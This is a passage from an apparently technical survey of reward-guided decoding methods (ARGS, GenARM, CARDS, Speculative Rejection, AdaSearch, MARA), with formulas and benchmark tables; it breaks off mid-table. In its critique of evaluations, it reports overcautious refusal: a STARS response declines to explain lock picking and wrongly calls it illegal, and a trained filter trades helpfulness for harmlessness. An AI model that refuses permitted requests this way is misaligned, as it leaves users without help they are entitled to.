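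They show that, with unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second. This can hold exactly only if the probabilities, averaged over completions, still fit the Bradley-Terry model, which isn't guaranteed. A probability of winning is more meaningful than an arbitrary score, but it isn't $V$. In the flight example, if the training responses came from the base model, the sympathetic opening would win 56% of comparisons, so even a perfectly trained partial-response model would still prefer it.

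A second theorem in the paper describes the output. The scores define a separate target distribution over prefixes of each length, and the next-token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of the target for length $i$ to the target for length $i-1$. These targets are generally inconsistent, because the probabilities of a prefix's one-token extensions don't sum to the probability of the prefix. Using $V$ would make them consistent. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch in exchange for a method that runs in time proportional to length.

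PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling) is a decoder that reweights the 10 most probable tokens at each step. The tests covered summaries of Reddit posts, dialogue and general instructions. The table gives the average reward over 100 samples, scored by a separate reward model trained on complete responses. The Controlled Decoding method trains a value function.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
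|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, where GPT-4 also preferred its output in 73% of comparisons. In dialogue, the difference of 0.09 is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.2. Best-of-10, which scores only complete responses, did much better on both dialogue and instructions.

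The average reward on summaries also depended on the number of prefixes in the training data. It was 1.64 with as many prefix pairs as original pairs, 2.32 with 1.5 times as many, and 2.23 with three times as many.

### Predicting the final reward

Developers can also train a value function on finished responses. They sample complete responses, or rollouts, from the base model, score each one with an ordinary reward model, and train the value function to predict that score from every prefix of the response. FUDGE (2021) introduced a predictor of this kind for attributes of the finished text, and Controlled Decoding (2023) applied the idea to rewards. Human comparisons are used only to train the reward model.

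With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average final reward. This average is well defined, unlike an ordinary reward model's score for a prefix, but it favours the sympathetic opening. Predicting $\exp(r/\beta)$ instead would target $V$ itself, though at small $\beta$ a few high-reward responses would dominate the loss.

Studies disagree about whether the extra training helps. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, Controlled Decoding was no better than ARGS on any task and much worse on summaries. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for summaries, using a beam search that generates text in blocks and keeps the candidates with the highest predicted value. The average reward was 3.2 for the base model, 3.55 for ARGS and 4.05 for FUDGE. The two studies used different language models and different ways of acting on the scores, and both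 tested these methods as baselines for the researchers' own.

Rashid and colleagues also object that every new base model needs new rollouts and a newly trained value function. This is because $V$ is defined by how the base model completes a prefix. But the objection may matter less for related models. Liu and colleagues trained a value function on responses from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used it to guide models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Average reward rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 12.8 points respectively.

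### Building the reward from token probabilities

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes the form of the reward model so that it produces a score for each token. The reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that a second language model, $\pi_r$, gives to its tokens:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses ordinary pairs of complete responses and the Bradley-Terry loss, with this sum times a constant as the reward. The trained $\pi_r$ then scores every token in the vocabulary in a single run. After training on harmlessness comparisons, it gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in advice about disagreements, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

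Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability rules out no set of preferences. Any reward function can be converted to this form by exponentiating it, dividing by the sum of the exponentiated rewards over all possible responses, and taking the logarithm. The result differs from the original only by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the preferences nor the target distribution.

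The theorem is about complete responses, however. GenARM samples the next token in proportion to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\,\pi_r(y_t)^{1/\beta}$ (both conditional on the prefix), which isn't the exact rule. The $\pi_r$ in the proof depends only on the rewards, whereas $V$ also depends on how likely the base model is to produce high-reward completions. If the blunt opening led to a full explanation 3% of the time instead of 30%, its value would fall to 1.57 and its probability under the target to 0.33. The ideal $\pi_r$ would not change, and at $\beta = 1$ GenARM would still sample the blunt opening 68% of the time.

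A trained $\pi_r$ only approximates this ideal, so experiments have to measure the error. Xu and colleagues generated responses of up to 128 tokens to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 compare them. GenARM beat ARGS in 65% of comparisons and lost 26%. Against DPO, which fine-tunes the language model directly on preference pairs, it won 48% and lost 45%. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep the same form of reward and extend it to several preferences at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, whose relative weights the user can set.

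### Process reward models

Developers usually train process reward models for mathematics, using labels for each step of a solution. Some have people mark each step as correct or incorrect. Others generate several completions from each step and record how many reach the right answer.

The second kind of label is an estimate of value. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model completes a prefix correctly with probability $p$, then

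$$V = 1 + p\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

A prefix with a higher success rate therefore always has a higher value. A correctness label measures something else, since a step can be correct without helping to reach a solution.

These labels are hard to obtain for human preferences because a polite opening is neither right nor wrong, and there is no final answer to check. Li and colleagues observe that developers typically don't design process reward models for alignment, and that models that score every token are expensive and unstable to train.

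### Scoring at natural boundaries

CARDS, from Li and colleagues, uses an ordinary reward model but scores text only at the end of a unit of meaning. A fragment such as "You should have" is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, while a prefix that ends with a complete sentence looks like a short response. To find the boundaries, CARDS calculates the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy tends to be low within a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment when entropy rises above a threshold, then accepts or rejects that segment.

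Li and colleagues tested how often the reward model still ranks the human-preferred response higher when it is given only the first part of each response. With a Llama-7B model on HH-RLHF, accuracy was closest to its full-response level when the prefixes ended at entropy boundaries. Scores for these prefixes also correlated most strongly with final scores. Accuracy was lower when the scores came from the language model's self-evaluation or from a reward derived from a fine-tuned model's probabilities.

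The exact method of finding boundaries seems to matter less than having them. When Li and colleagues ended segments at full stops instead, GPT-4's average rating rose slightly, from 7.66 to 7.80, although the base model had to run 55% more often. Putting boundaries in the wrong places did more harm. To process four responses in parallel, the researchers ended all four segments at the same token, based on the average entropy. The average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74, and GPT-4's rating fell to 7.48.

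They also found that longer prefixes get higher scores on average. A fixed threshold would therefore be too strict early in a response or too lenient later, so CARDS raises its threshold as the text grows.

### How well early scores predict final ones

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of a useful early score in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. Their method speeds up best-of-N by abandoning low-scoring candidates partway through. They generated 1,000 responses to a prompt asking how to hack into someone's bank account, and scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the highest final reward, 8.19, had an early score of 2.92. Stopping every response with an early score below 2.92 would have kept that response and saved about 85.5% of the tokens.

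That saving assumes a perfectly placed cutoff, which nobody could have known before the responses were complete. Sun and colleagues also measured the correlation between early and final scores on 100 random prompts and found it generally positive, though they expect its strength to vary between prompts.

A positive correlation between early and final scores doesn't guarantee that the best response survives early rejection. Suppose the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Discarding the lower half of 1,000 candidates would lose the one with the highest final score about 3% of the time, and keeping only the top tenth would lose it about 35% of the time. Real errors may also be systematic. If the reward model gives low scores to blunt openings, the decoder will discard every response that begins that way, including the one that would have ended best.

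Correlation also ignores scale, which matters if the decoder puts the scores into an exponential. Sun and colleagues' second response to the hacking prompt, which is harmful, scored −1.88 early and −0.50 at the end. The gap between the two responses' scores grew from 4.80 to 8.69. At $\beta = 1$, the better response would get about 120 times the weight of the other with the early scores, and about 5,900 times with the final scores.

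A correlation across many prompts can be high merely because some prompts get high scores for any response. Sun and colleagues avoid this by calculating the correlation separately for each prompt. The correlations that Li and colleagues report across HH-RLHF may partly reflect differences between prompts, which don't help a decoder choose between candidates for the same prompt.

### When steering leaves the training data behind

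All these measurements use text that a language model generated without guidance. Once a decoder uses the scores to choose tokens, it produces different prefixes. If it makes each of 20 tokens 1.5 times as likely as the base model does, the whole prefix becomes about 3,300 times as likely. A value function trained on the base model's responses may have had almost no similar prefixes in its training data, so its predictions are least reliable on the prefixes it now has to score. Errors can then compound, since each choice determines the next prefix.

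Value functions that predict average reward have a further problem. Their predictions are based on unguided responses, so they underestimate prefixes from which good steering could raise the reward a lot. After the blunt opening, the base model averages 0.9 because it usually writes a muddled answer, but a decoder that follows the target at $\beta = 1$ would steer away from that answer and average 2.69. After the sympathetic opening, the two averages are 1.1 and 1.23. The exact $V$ doesn't have this problem, even though it is defined using the base model's completions, because averaging exponentials accounts for the steering.

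Liu and colleagues address both problems with iterative value refinement. They sample four responses per prompt from the base model, score them, and train a value function to predict the final reward from each prefix. They then guide the base model with this value function, collect new responses, and train the value function on those. The new responses contain more of the prefixes that guided decoding reaches, and their final rewards reflect guided completions.

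In dialogue, with blockwise beam search, the average reward was about 2.7 for FUDGE, 2.8 for the paper's method after one round and 3.1 after two. A third round added about 0.05. On summaries, the second round raised the reward from 4.25 to 4.3, so most of the improvement over FUDGE's 4.05 came before the method used any guided data. GPT-4 preferred the two-round method's dialogue responses to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE's.

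The refined value function estimates average reward under a guided decoder and leaves out the penalty for moving away from the base model, so it still differs from the $V$ of the exact rule. In the flight example, using the steered averages of 2.69 and 1.23 in place of $\beta \log V$ would give the blunt opening a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.68. To recover $V$ from guided responses, the training would have to weight each one by how much more or less likely it was under the base model than under the guided decoder, and Liu and colleagues' loss has no such weights. The training compute their method needs also grows with each round.

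## Rejecting and resampling segments

Prefix scores let a decoder discard weak text before a response is complete. It can start many responses at once and abandon those that score badly, or write one response and resample each segment until a candidate passes.

### Pruning a pool of responses

Sun and colleagues built Speculative Rejection around the memory limit of a graphics processor (GPU). While a language model generates, it stores intermediate results for every token of every response, so memory use grows with length. Best-of-N has to leave room for all $N$ responses at full length, and much of that room stays empty early on. Speculative Rejection fills it with extra responses, then removes some as the others grow:

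1. Start a very large batch, for example 5,000 responses, which would run out of memory if they all continued to the end.
2. Generate until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score every prefix with the reward model. A response that has already ended gets its final score.
4. Drop a fixed fraction of the responses, such as half, starting from the lowest score.
5. Continue the rest, and repeat from step 2 until every remaining response has ended. Return the one with the highest final reward.

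Suppose 5,000 responses fill the memory at 50 tokens each. Dropping half lets the other 2,500 reach about 100 tokens, and dropping half again lets 1,250 reach about 200. The decoder therefore makes most of its rejections when the responses are shortest and their scores are least predictive of the final reward. In Sun and colleagues' tests, dropping a smaller fraction each time raised the final reward but took slightly longer. Dropping nothing makes the method the same as best-of-N.

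The cutoff is relative, because the decoder ranks prefixes of roughly equal length for the same prompt. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards therefore doesn't affect which prefixes are kept, and neither does the tendency of longer prefixes to score higher. One exception is a response that ends early, because its final score is compared with the scores of unfinished text. This may make short answers more likely to be kept.

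The tests used instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. Speculative Rejection ran on one GPU, which could hold at most 120 complete responses at a time. Sun and colleagues ran best-of-N with $N$ doubling from 120, on one GPU, to 3,840, the equivalent of 32 GPUs. With Llama-3-8B as the base model and a reward model built on Mistral-7B, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one, with similar delay. A single GPU could run best-of-N in successive batches, but the user would wait 16 to 32 times as long. The advantage was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has had alignment training. It writes shorter responses, so the memory fills fewer times and the decoder has fewer chances to reject.

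GPT-4-Turbo also compared the responses with those from best-of-120. These runs used a different reward model, and Speculative Rejection dropped half the pool each time. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 51.6 |
| Best-of-1,920 | 76.3 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
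| Speculative Rejection | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

On Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection behaves like best-of-N with between 960 and 1,920 candidates. The Llama-3-8B result is harder to explain as best-of-N with less compute, since doubling $N$ from 1,920 to 3,840 lowered the win rate on that model. Early pruning may change what kind of response the decoder selects, as well as how many candidates it evaluates.

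### Accepting one segment at a time

CARDS, the method of Li and colleagues, extends a single response:

1. Generate tokens from the base model until the entropy of the next-token distribution reaches a threshold or the segment has 32 tokens.
2. Use an ordinary reward model to score the prompt followed by the accepted text and the new segment.
3. Compute the acceptance probability, where $\tau(t)$ is the reward threshold at the segment's last token, $t$:

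$$a = \min\left(1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_{\le t}) - \tau(t)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below $a$, add the segment to the response. Otherwise delete the segment and generate another from the same point.
5. Repeat until the response ends.

Li and colleagues set the entropy threshold to 3.0 for llama-7b and 2.0 for mistral-7b. With natural logarithms, 3.0 is the entropy of an even choice among about 20 tokens, and 2.0 is that of an even choice among about 7. They recommend adjusting the threshold until responses split into 5 to 10 segments.

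The reward threshold rises in a straight line as the response grows:

$$\tau(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{n}\,(r_{\text{goal}} - r_0)$$

Here $n$ is the maximum length, 128 tokens in the tests, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the final reward the developer wants. The starting value, $r_0$, was halfway between the goal and the reward model's score for the prompt alone. Li and colleagues started above the prompt's score to make the early checks stricter, because they consider the first segments the most important.

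For llama-7b, the goal was 8.5 and $\beta$ was 0.7. Suppose the prompt alone scores 0.5. The threshold starts at 4.5 and rises to 5 after 16 tokens, 6.5 after 64 and 8.5 after 128. If the first segment has 16 tokens and brings the score to 4.3, the decoder accepts it with probability $\exp((4.3 - 5)/0.7) = \exp(-1)$, or about 0.37. The probability would be 0.14 for a score of 3.6 and 1 for any score of 5 or more.

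This is quasi-rejection sampling applied to one segment, with $\tau$ as the cap. A segment that scores 5 and one that scores 9 are both certain to be accepted, so the decoder does not favor the better one. Li and colleagues set $\tau$ at the average reward they expect, so good segments will often exceed it. The error bound of Eikema and colleagues depends on how often the target exceeds the cap, so it gives little assurance here.

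### Where the rule departs from the target

Even if no score exceeded the cap, CARDS would follow the target distribution only if it scored segments with the value function $V$. Li and colleagues write out the exact rule for segments and simplify it by first replacing $\beta \log V$ with the average final reward, then replacing that average with the reward model's score for the prefix.

In the flight example, a threshold of 1.5 at $\beta = 1$ therefore favours the sympathetic opening as strongly as reweighting by the prefix score did. The opening's share is 73%, compared with 32% in the target. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces the share to 50%, but only because the decoder then accepts everything.

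Li and colleagues also state that the method produces responses with rewards no lower than the threshold. This holds only in the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, when the rule becomes a hard cutoff. When $\beta$ is above zero, the decoder accepts some segments below the threshold, as it might accept the segment that scored 4.3. In the main llama-7b test, the average reward was 8.30, below the goal of 8.5. In a separate comparison, a hard cutoff gave an average reward of 9.01 and the probabilistic rule gave 8.71, but the hard cutoff needed 46% more model runs.

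Other measurements are difficult to reconcile with the acceptance rule. With the same goal of 8.5, the average reward was 7.85 at $\beta = 0.1$, 8.71 at 0.7 and 3.50 at 2. At 0.1 the rule is almost a hard cutoff, so the reward should have been close to 9.01. At 2 the decoder accepts low-scoring segments more readily, which should bring the average closer to the unfiltered model's 5.80, not well below it. Li and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 0.5 and 0.8 and don't explain the drop.

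### How much CARDS improved the responses

Li and colleagues tested helpfulness on HH-RLHF prompts and safety on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and SafeRLHF. The safety rows show the fraction of attacks that GPT-4o judged successful, so lower is better. GPT-4 and Claude-3 rated helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Measure | llama-7b, unfiltered | llama-7b, best-of-20 | llama-7b, CARDS | mistral-7b, unfiltered | mistral-7b, best-of-20 | mistral-7b, CARDS |
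|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5.80 | 7.65 | 8.30 | 5.05 | 7.61 | 12.49 |
| GPT-4 rating | 5.26 | 5.80 | 6.28 | 7.05 | 7.45 | 7.65 |
| Claude-3 rating | 6.49 | 6.55 | 7.14 | 7.89 | 7.79 | 8.05 |
| AdvBench attacks | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SafeRLHF attacks | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The average rewards come from the same reward model that did the filtering, so they show that the search found text this model scores highly. That is weaker evidence that people would prefer the text. The GPT-4 ratings also rose, but only by 0.60 points for mistral-7b.

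Li and colleagues also scored each base model's responses with the reward model used for the other. For llama-7b, the average rose from 1.58 without filtering to 3.89 with CARDS, so a large part of the improvement carried over. For mistral-7b, it rose only from 6.05 to 6.14, compared with the increase of more than 7 points in the table. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to slight differences in which responses the two reward models score highly.

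Results also depend on the quality of the reward model. When a smaller reward model with 3 billion parameters guided llama-7b, CARDS received a GPT-4 rating of 5.48, barely above the unfiltered model's 5.26. The token-by-token method ARGS fell to 3.49 with the same reward model.

Safety improved much less than reward. Nearly every AdvBench attack succeeded against the unfiltered llama-7b, and 93% still succeeded with CARDS. A filter can only select a refusal if the base model generates one, and llama-7b apparently almost never did. The reward model may also have given some harmful answers high scores.

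### Choosing the length of a segment

With shorter segments, each rejection discards less text. Suppose a response has four segments, and a quarter of the candidates for each are acceptable regardless of the earlier segments. Redrawing one segment at a time takes 16 segment draws on average, as much text as four complete responses. Drawing complete responses until all four segments are acceptable takes 256 responses on average. But with shorter segments, the reward model must also run more often, on text that may contain little to evaluate.

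CARDS uses entropy to decide where each segment ends, so segment length varies with the text. In *STARS*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) keep CARDS's acceptance rule and rising threshold but score the text every 32 tokens. They object that finding boundaries by entropy adds computation, although the base model already produces the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

Fixed-length segments can end mid-sentence, and ordinary reward models are unreliable on fragments. Quamar and colleagues say they avoid this problem by using process reward models. However, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes the scorer used for helpfulness and harmlessness in both papers as a general-purpose reward model trained on human preference data. That training gives it no special ability to score 32-token fragments.

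Quamar and colleagues did not test STARS against CARDS, so it is unclear how much quality is lost by using fixed segments. Li and colleagues found that scoring was more accurate at entropy boundaries, which suggests that fixed segments lose some quality. However, fixed segments are convenient for batching, because responses processed together all reach their checks at the same token.

Quamar and colleagues compared STARS with best-of-10 on six models, using about the same amount of computation. On HH-RLHF, STARS beat the unfiltered models in 62.5% to 73.3% of comparisons, and best-of-10 beat them in 63.6% to 74.6%. The two methods' win rates never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points on the same model. With 300 prompts, sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size.

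All these comparisons used a GPT model as the judge. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Quamar and colleagues instructed it to consider only how harmless and non-toxic the responses were, so an evasive or inaccurate refusal could win. In one of their examples, the STARS response refuses to explain lock picking and adds that lock picking is illegal in the United States, a claim the judge was not instructed to check.

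Different tasks may also need different segment lengths. For mathematics, the AdaSearch experiments used blocks of 64 tokens because 32-token blocks often cut off a reasoning step.

### Spending more on the opening

AdaSearch, the method in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, divides a response into four blocks, draws a set number of candidates for each and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no acceptance threshold. An even schedule draws 30 candidates per block, and the main uneven schedule draws 64, 32, 16 and 8. Both draw 120 candidates in total. With 32-token blocks, that is 3,840 tokens, as many as best-of-30 generates with 128-token responses.

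Quamar and colleagues justify the emphasis on the opening by measuring how much candidate scores vary, since extra candidates are more useful when they differ. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. But first-block scores predicted final scores less well than later ones did, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.97 at the third block. AdaSearch therefore draws over half of its candidates in the opening, where scores are least reliable.

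The falling variance alone doesn't justify such a steep schedule. The best of 64 normally distributed scores is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.04 for the best of 30. If scores in each block were normally distributed with the reported variances, and the improvements added up, the even schedule would give a slightly higher total reward. The uneven schedule makes more sense if the opening also affects what comes later. For example, the base model is less likely to continue with harmful instructions once a response has begun with a refusal.

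GPT-4.1 compared the filtered responses with unfiltered ones on four datasets. HH-RLHF and HarmfulQA tested harmlessness, IMDb tested whether the model wrote positive film reviews, and GSM-8K tested school mathematics. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over eight models. The growing and shrinking rows also average over three schedules each, which differ in steepness.

| Method | HH-RLHF | HarmfulQA | IMDb | GSM-8K |
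|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 70.5 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 55.1 |
| Blocks, growing budget | 72.5 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 57.6 |
| Blocks, even budget | 75.4 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| Blocks, shrinking budget | 76.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 64.4 |

Shrinking budgets did best on every dataset, but most of the improvement over best-of-30 came from choosing block by block. Switching from best-of-30 to an even budget added between 4 and 8 points, and then switching to a shrinking budget added less than 2. Some individual models did slightly better with the even budget, such as Pythia-6.9B and an already preference-trained Llama model on HarmfulQA. Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that the best schedule depends on the task. The end of a story or the final lines of a program may benefit from more candidates than the beginning.

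The mathematics average obscures losses for some models. With a shrinking budget, the win rate was 40% for Llama-2-7B, 42% for DeepSeek-7B and 19% for Pythia-6.9B, all below the 50% mark at which the judge favors neither the filtered nor the unfiltered responses. Quamar and colleagues point to these models' limited reasoning ability, but that doesn't explain why a model would do worse with filtering than without it. Part of the cause may be that the scorer looked for markers such as "Step 1", which some of the models didn't write.

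They also report that small models with AdaSearch beat Llama-405B, which is more than 50 times their size. Mistral-7B's win rate against Llama-405B on HH-RLHF rose from 43.8% without filtering to 73.8%. As in the STARS tests, the judge considered only harmlessness, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Mistral-7B became more capable or helpful.

Keeping only the best-scoring candidate makes AdaSearch depend heavily on the early scores. In the flight example, a pool of 64 openings would almost certainly contain some sympathetic ones, and the decoder would always choose one. A variant called AdaBeam reduces this dependence by keeping several prefixes, with more of them in the early blocks. With Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, AdaBeam won 82.2% of comparisons with a shrinking budget and 78.5% with an even one.

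### When every candidate fails

A method with an absolute threshold may reject one segment after another, whereas a method that ranks candidates always returns one, even if they are all poor. If every continuation scores 3.5 below the threshold at $\beta = 0.7$, the decoder accepts each with probability $\exp(-5)$, or about 0.7%, and needs about 150 draws on average. Li and colleagues' published algorithm for CARDS doesn't limit the number of draws. The problem may get worse late in a response, because the threshold keeps rising even if the accepted text's score has fallen behind it.

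The STARS experiments allowed 20 candidates per block and then accepted a candidate regardless of its score. Such a limit rarely matters when candidates are likely to be accepted. The chance that all 20 fail is about 1 in 10,000 when the acceptance probability is 0.37, but rises to 36% when it is 0.05.

Output quality depends partly on which candidate the decoder accepts when it reaches the resampling limit. If it keeps the last candidate, it returns text that has just failed the test, which on average scores lower than an unfiltered draw. Quamar and colleagues describe accepting the best candidate so far instead, which turns the failed search into best-of-N for that segment. Both fallbacks also move the output away from the distribution that the acceptance rule would give, most of all on prompts where good continuations are rare.

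CARDS, STARS and AdaSearch can only choose what follows the text they have already accepted. If that text contains an error, such as a sentence that wrongly calls a ticket non-refundable, sampling more candidates won't remove it.

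## Accepting or rejecting single tokens

The shortest segment a decoder can check is one token. Checking each token lets the decoder stop a bad word before it becomes part of the response. Some methods train a small network to accept or reject each token. Others apply a fixed rule, such as the grammar of a programming language.

### MARA: a small network that checks each candidate

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Accept or Reject*, call their method MARA (Micro token-level Accept-Reject Aligning). It adds one token as follows:

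1. The base model computes its next-token distribution. The decoder truncates it with both top-k ($k = 50$) and top-p ($p = 0.95$), and sorts the remaining candidates from most to least probable.
2. The base model processes the text with the first candidate added. A small network receives the resulting hidden state, the base model's internal representation of the text so far, and accepts or rejects the candidate.
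3. If the network accepts, the candidate joins the response and the decoder returns to step 1. If it rejects, the decoder removes the candidate and tries the next one.
4. If only one candidate is left, the decoder accepts it whatever the network's output.

The network has three fully connected layers and about 4 million parameters when the base model has 8 billion. It can be this small because it uses the base model's hidden states, which already encode information about the text's meaning. The method therefore needs access to those states.

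Let $a_k$ be the probability that the network accepts candidate $k$. The decoder outputs that candidate only if the network has rejected all the earlier ones, so with $K$ candidates

$$P(\text{candidate } k) = a_k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} (1 - a_j), \qquad a_K = 1$$

Suppose the text so far is "You" and four candidates remain after truncation:

| Candidate | Base probability | Acceptance probability | Output probability |
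|---|---|---|---|
| should | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| can | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| may | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| must | 0.10 | 1 (forced) | 0.02 |

The base probabilities determine only which candidates make the list and in what order; they don't appear in the formula. If the network accepted everything, the decoder would always choose the most probable token, so it would not reproduce the base model. To match the base model here, the network would have to accept the first three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

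### When the network rejects everything

The forced acceptance in step 4 keeps generation going, but it can select a poor token. If the network accepts each candidate in the example with probability 0.05, it rejects the first three 86% of the time. The decoder then outputs "must", the least likely candidate, even though the network would almost certainly have rejected it too. Zhang and colleagues defend the rule as a balance between quality and diversity. Choosing the candidate with the highest acceptance probability would be a safer fallback.

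The same rule turns the filter off when the base model gives one token nearly all the probability. If a token has a probability of 0.96, top-p truncation at 0.95 leaves only that token, and the decoder has to accept it. MARA therefore can't stop the base model from completing a harmful phrase when each remaining token has a probability that high.

In tests with Llama-3.2-1B, 66% to 74% of accepted tokens were the first candidate, depending on the truncation settings, and over 95% were among the first three. This suggests that the decoder rarely reaches the end of a long list. The figures don't show how often the decoder was forced to accept the last candidate, because in a short list that candidate is also among the first three.

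Longer candidate lists generally helped. With Llama-3.1-8B, raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9 and $k$ from 10 to 40 increased the number of candidates from 6 to 27, and the net preference for MARA's responses over the base model's rose from 27% to 44%. Raising $k$ alone at $p = 0.7$ added only 2 points, so most of the increase came from $p$.

### How MARA learns which tokens to reject

Zhang and colleagues train the network with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without labeling individual tokens as good or bad. The network receives a reward only after its decisions have produced a complete response, and each token incurs a penalty for moving away from the base model's distribution. Over many responses, the network learns which rejections tend to lead to high final rewards, so no reward model has to score an unfinished sentence.

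The final reward combines two models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_r R(x,y) - \alpha_c C(x,y)$$

Zhang and colleagues weighted the two scores equally for Llama models. For Mistral models, they doubled the weight of helpfulness because they thought these models favoured safety too much over usefulness.

Runs with penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1 ended with similar scores, although a larger coefficient should keep the reward lower because it plays the same role as $\beta$ in the target distribution. The penalty apparently did little to limit how far training moved the output, which leaves truncation as the main safeguard against unnatural text.

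### Results on Llama and Mistral

Zhang and colleagues compared responses with and without MARA on prompts from three safety datasets. A response won only if it scored better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If it was better on one and worse on the other, the comparison was a tie. The table gives wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons:

| Base model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
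|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.7 | 36.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 35.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.2 | 31.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 11.1 | 17.4 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 4.5 | 14.3 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 11.1 |

These comparisons used the same two scoring models that supplied the training reward. The BeaverTails and HarmfulQA prompts were new to the network, but it had already been trained on these models' scores. Like CARDS's average rewards, the higher scores are therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the responses.

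The improvements were much smaller on Mistral, averaging 9% to 16% per dataset compared with 33% to 52% on Llama. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the SafeRLHF result comes from 43 wins, 34 losses and 122 ties, a difference small enough to be chance.

The separate scores may explain why there were so many ties. With Mistral-7B-v0.3 on HarmfulQA, MARA's responses were more often harmless than the base model's (by a net 65%) but less often helpful (by a net 43%). The network had largely traded helpfulness for harmlessness, and the scoring rule counts each such trade as a tie. Training on the helpfulness score alone reversed the trade.

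MARA also beat models fine-tuned with RLHF by an average of 19% and those fine-tuned with DPO by 13%. The judging gives MARA an advantage over DPO, because MARA trains on scores that DPO does not use. Even so, MARA and DPO performed equally well for Llama-3.1-8B on SafeRLHF.

A network trained with one base model also worked with others. The one trained with Llama-3.1-8B improved Mistral-7B-v0.3 by 5% to 14%. This is surprising, because there is no reason to expect different model families to represent the same text the same way internally. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the network being separate from the language model, but that doesn't explain how it can use another family's hidden states.

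### Filters that allow or forbid each token

A program can check some requirements without a trained network, such as whether a database query follows the grammar of its language or whether a word is on a banned list. The target distribution is then the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable responses, which corresponds to a reward of zero for those and minus infinity for all others.

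At each position, such a filter divides the vocabulary into allowed and forbidden tokens. Let $Z$ be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed ones, a one-token counterpart of the constant $Z(x)$. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, compare three ways to draw an allowed token:

- Token masking checks the whole vocabulary, sets the forbidden probabilities to zero and divides the others by $Z$.
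- Simple rejection draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If the token is forbidden, it draws again from the same distribution. This takes $1/Z$ draws on average.
- Adaptive rejection also draws and checks one token at a time, but removes each rejected token so that it can't draw it again.

All three give the same distribution. Adaptive rejection removes only forbidden tokens, so the allowed ones keep their relative probabilities. MARA instead considers tokens in a fixed order, so with a strict rule it would always return the most probable allowed token.

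The number of checks can differ enormously. Adaptive rejection encounters a forbidden token with probability $p$ only if it draws that token before any allowed one, which happens with probability $p/(p+Z)$. The average number of draws is therefore

$$1 + \sum_{\text{forbidden tokens}} \frac{p}{p + Z}$$

Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $Z = 0.01$. The other 0.99 may belong to two forbidden tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.09, or be divided equally among 1,000 forbidden tokens:

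| Method | Checks, two forbidden tokens | Checks, 1,000 forbidden tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Simple rejection | 100 | 100 |
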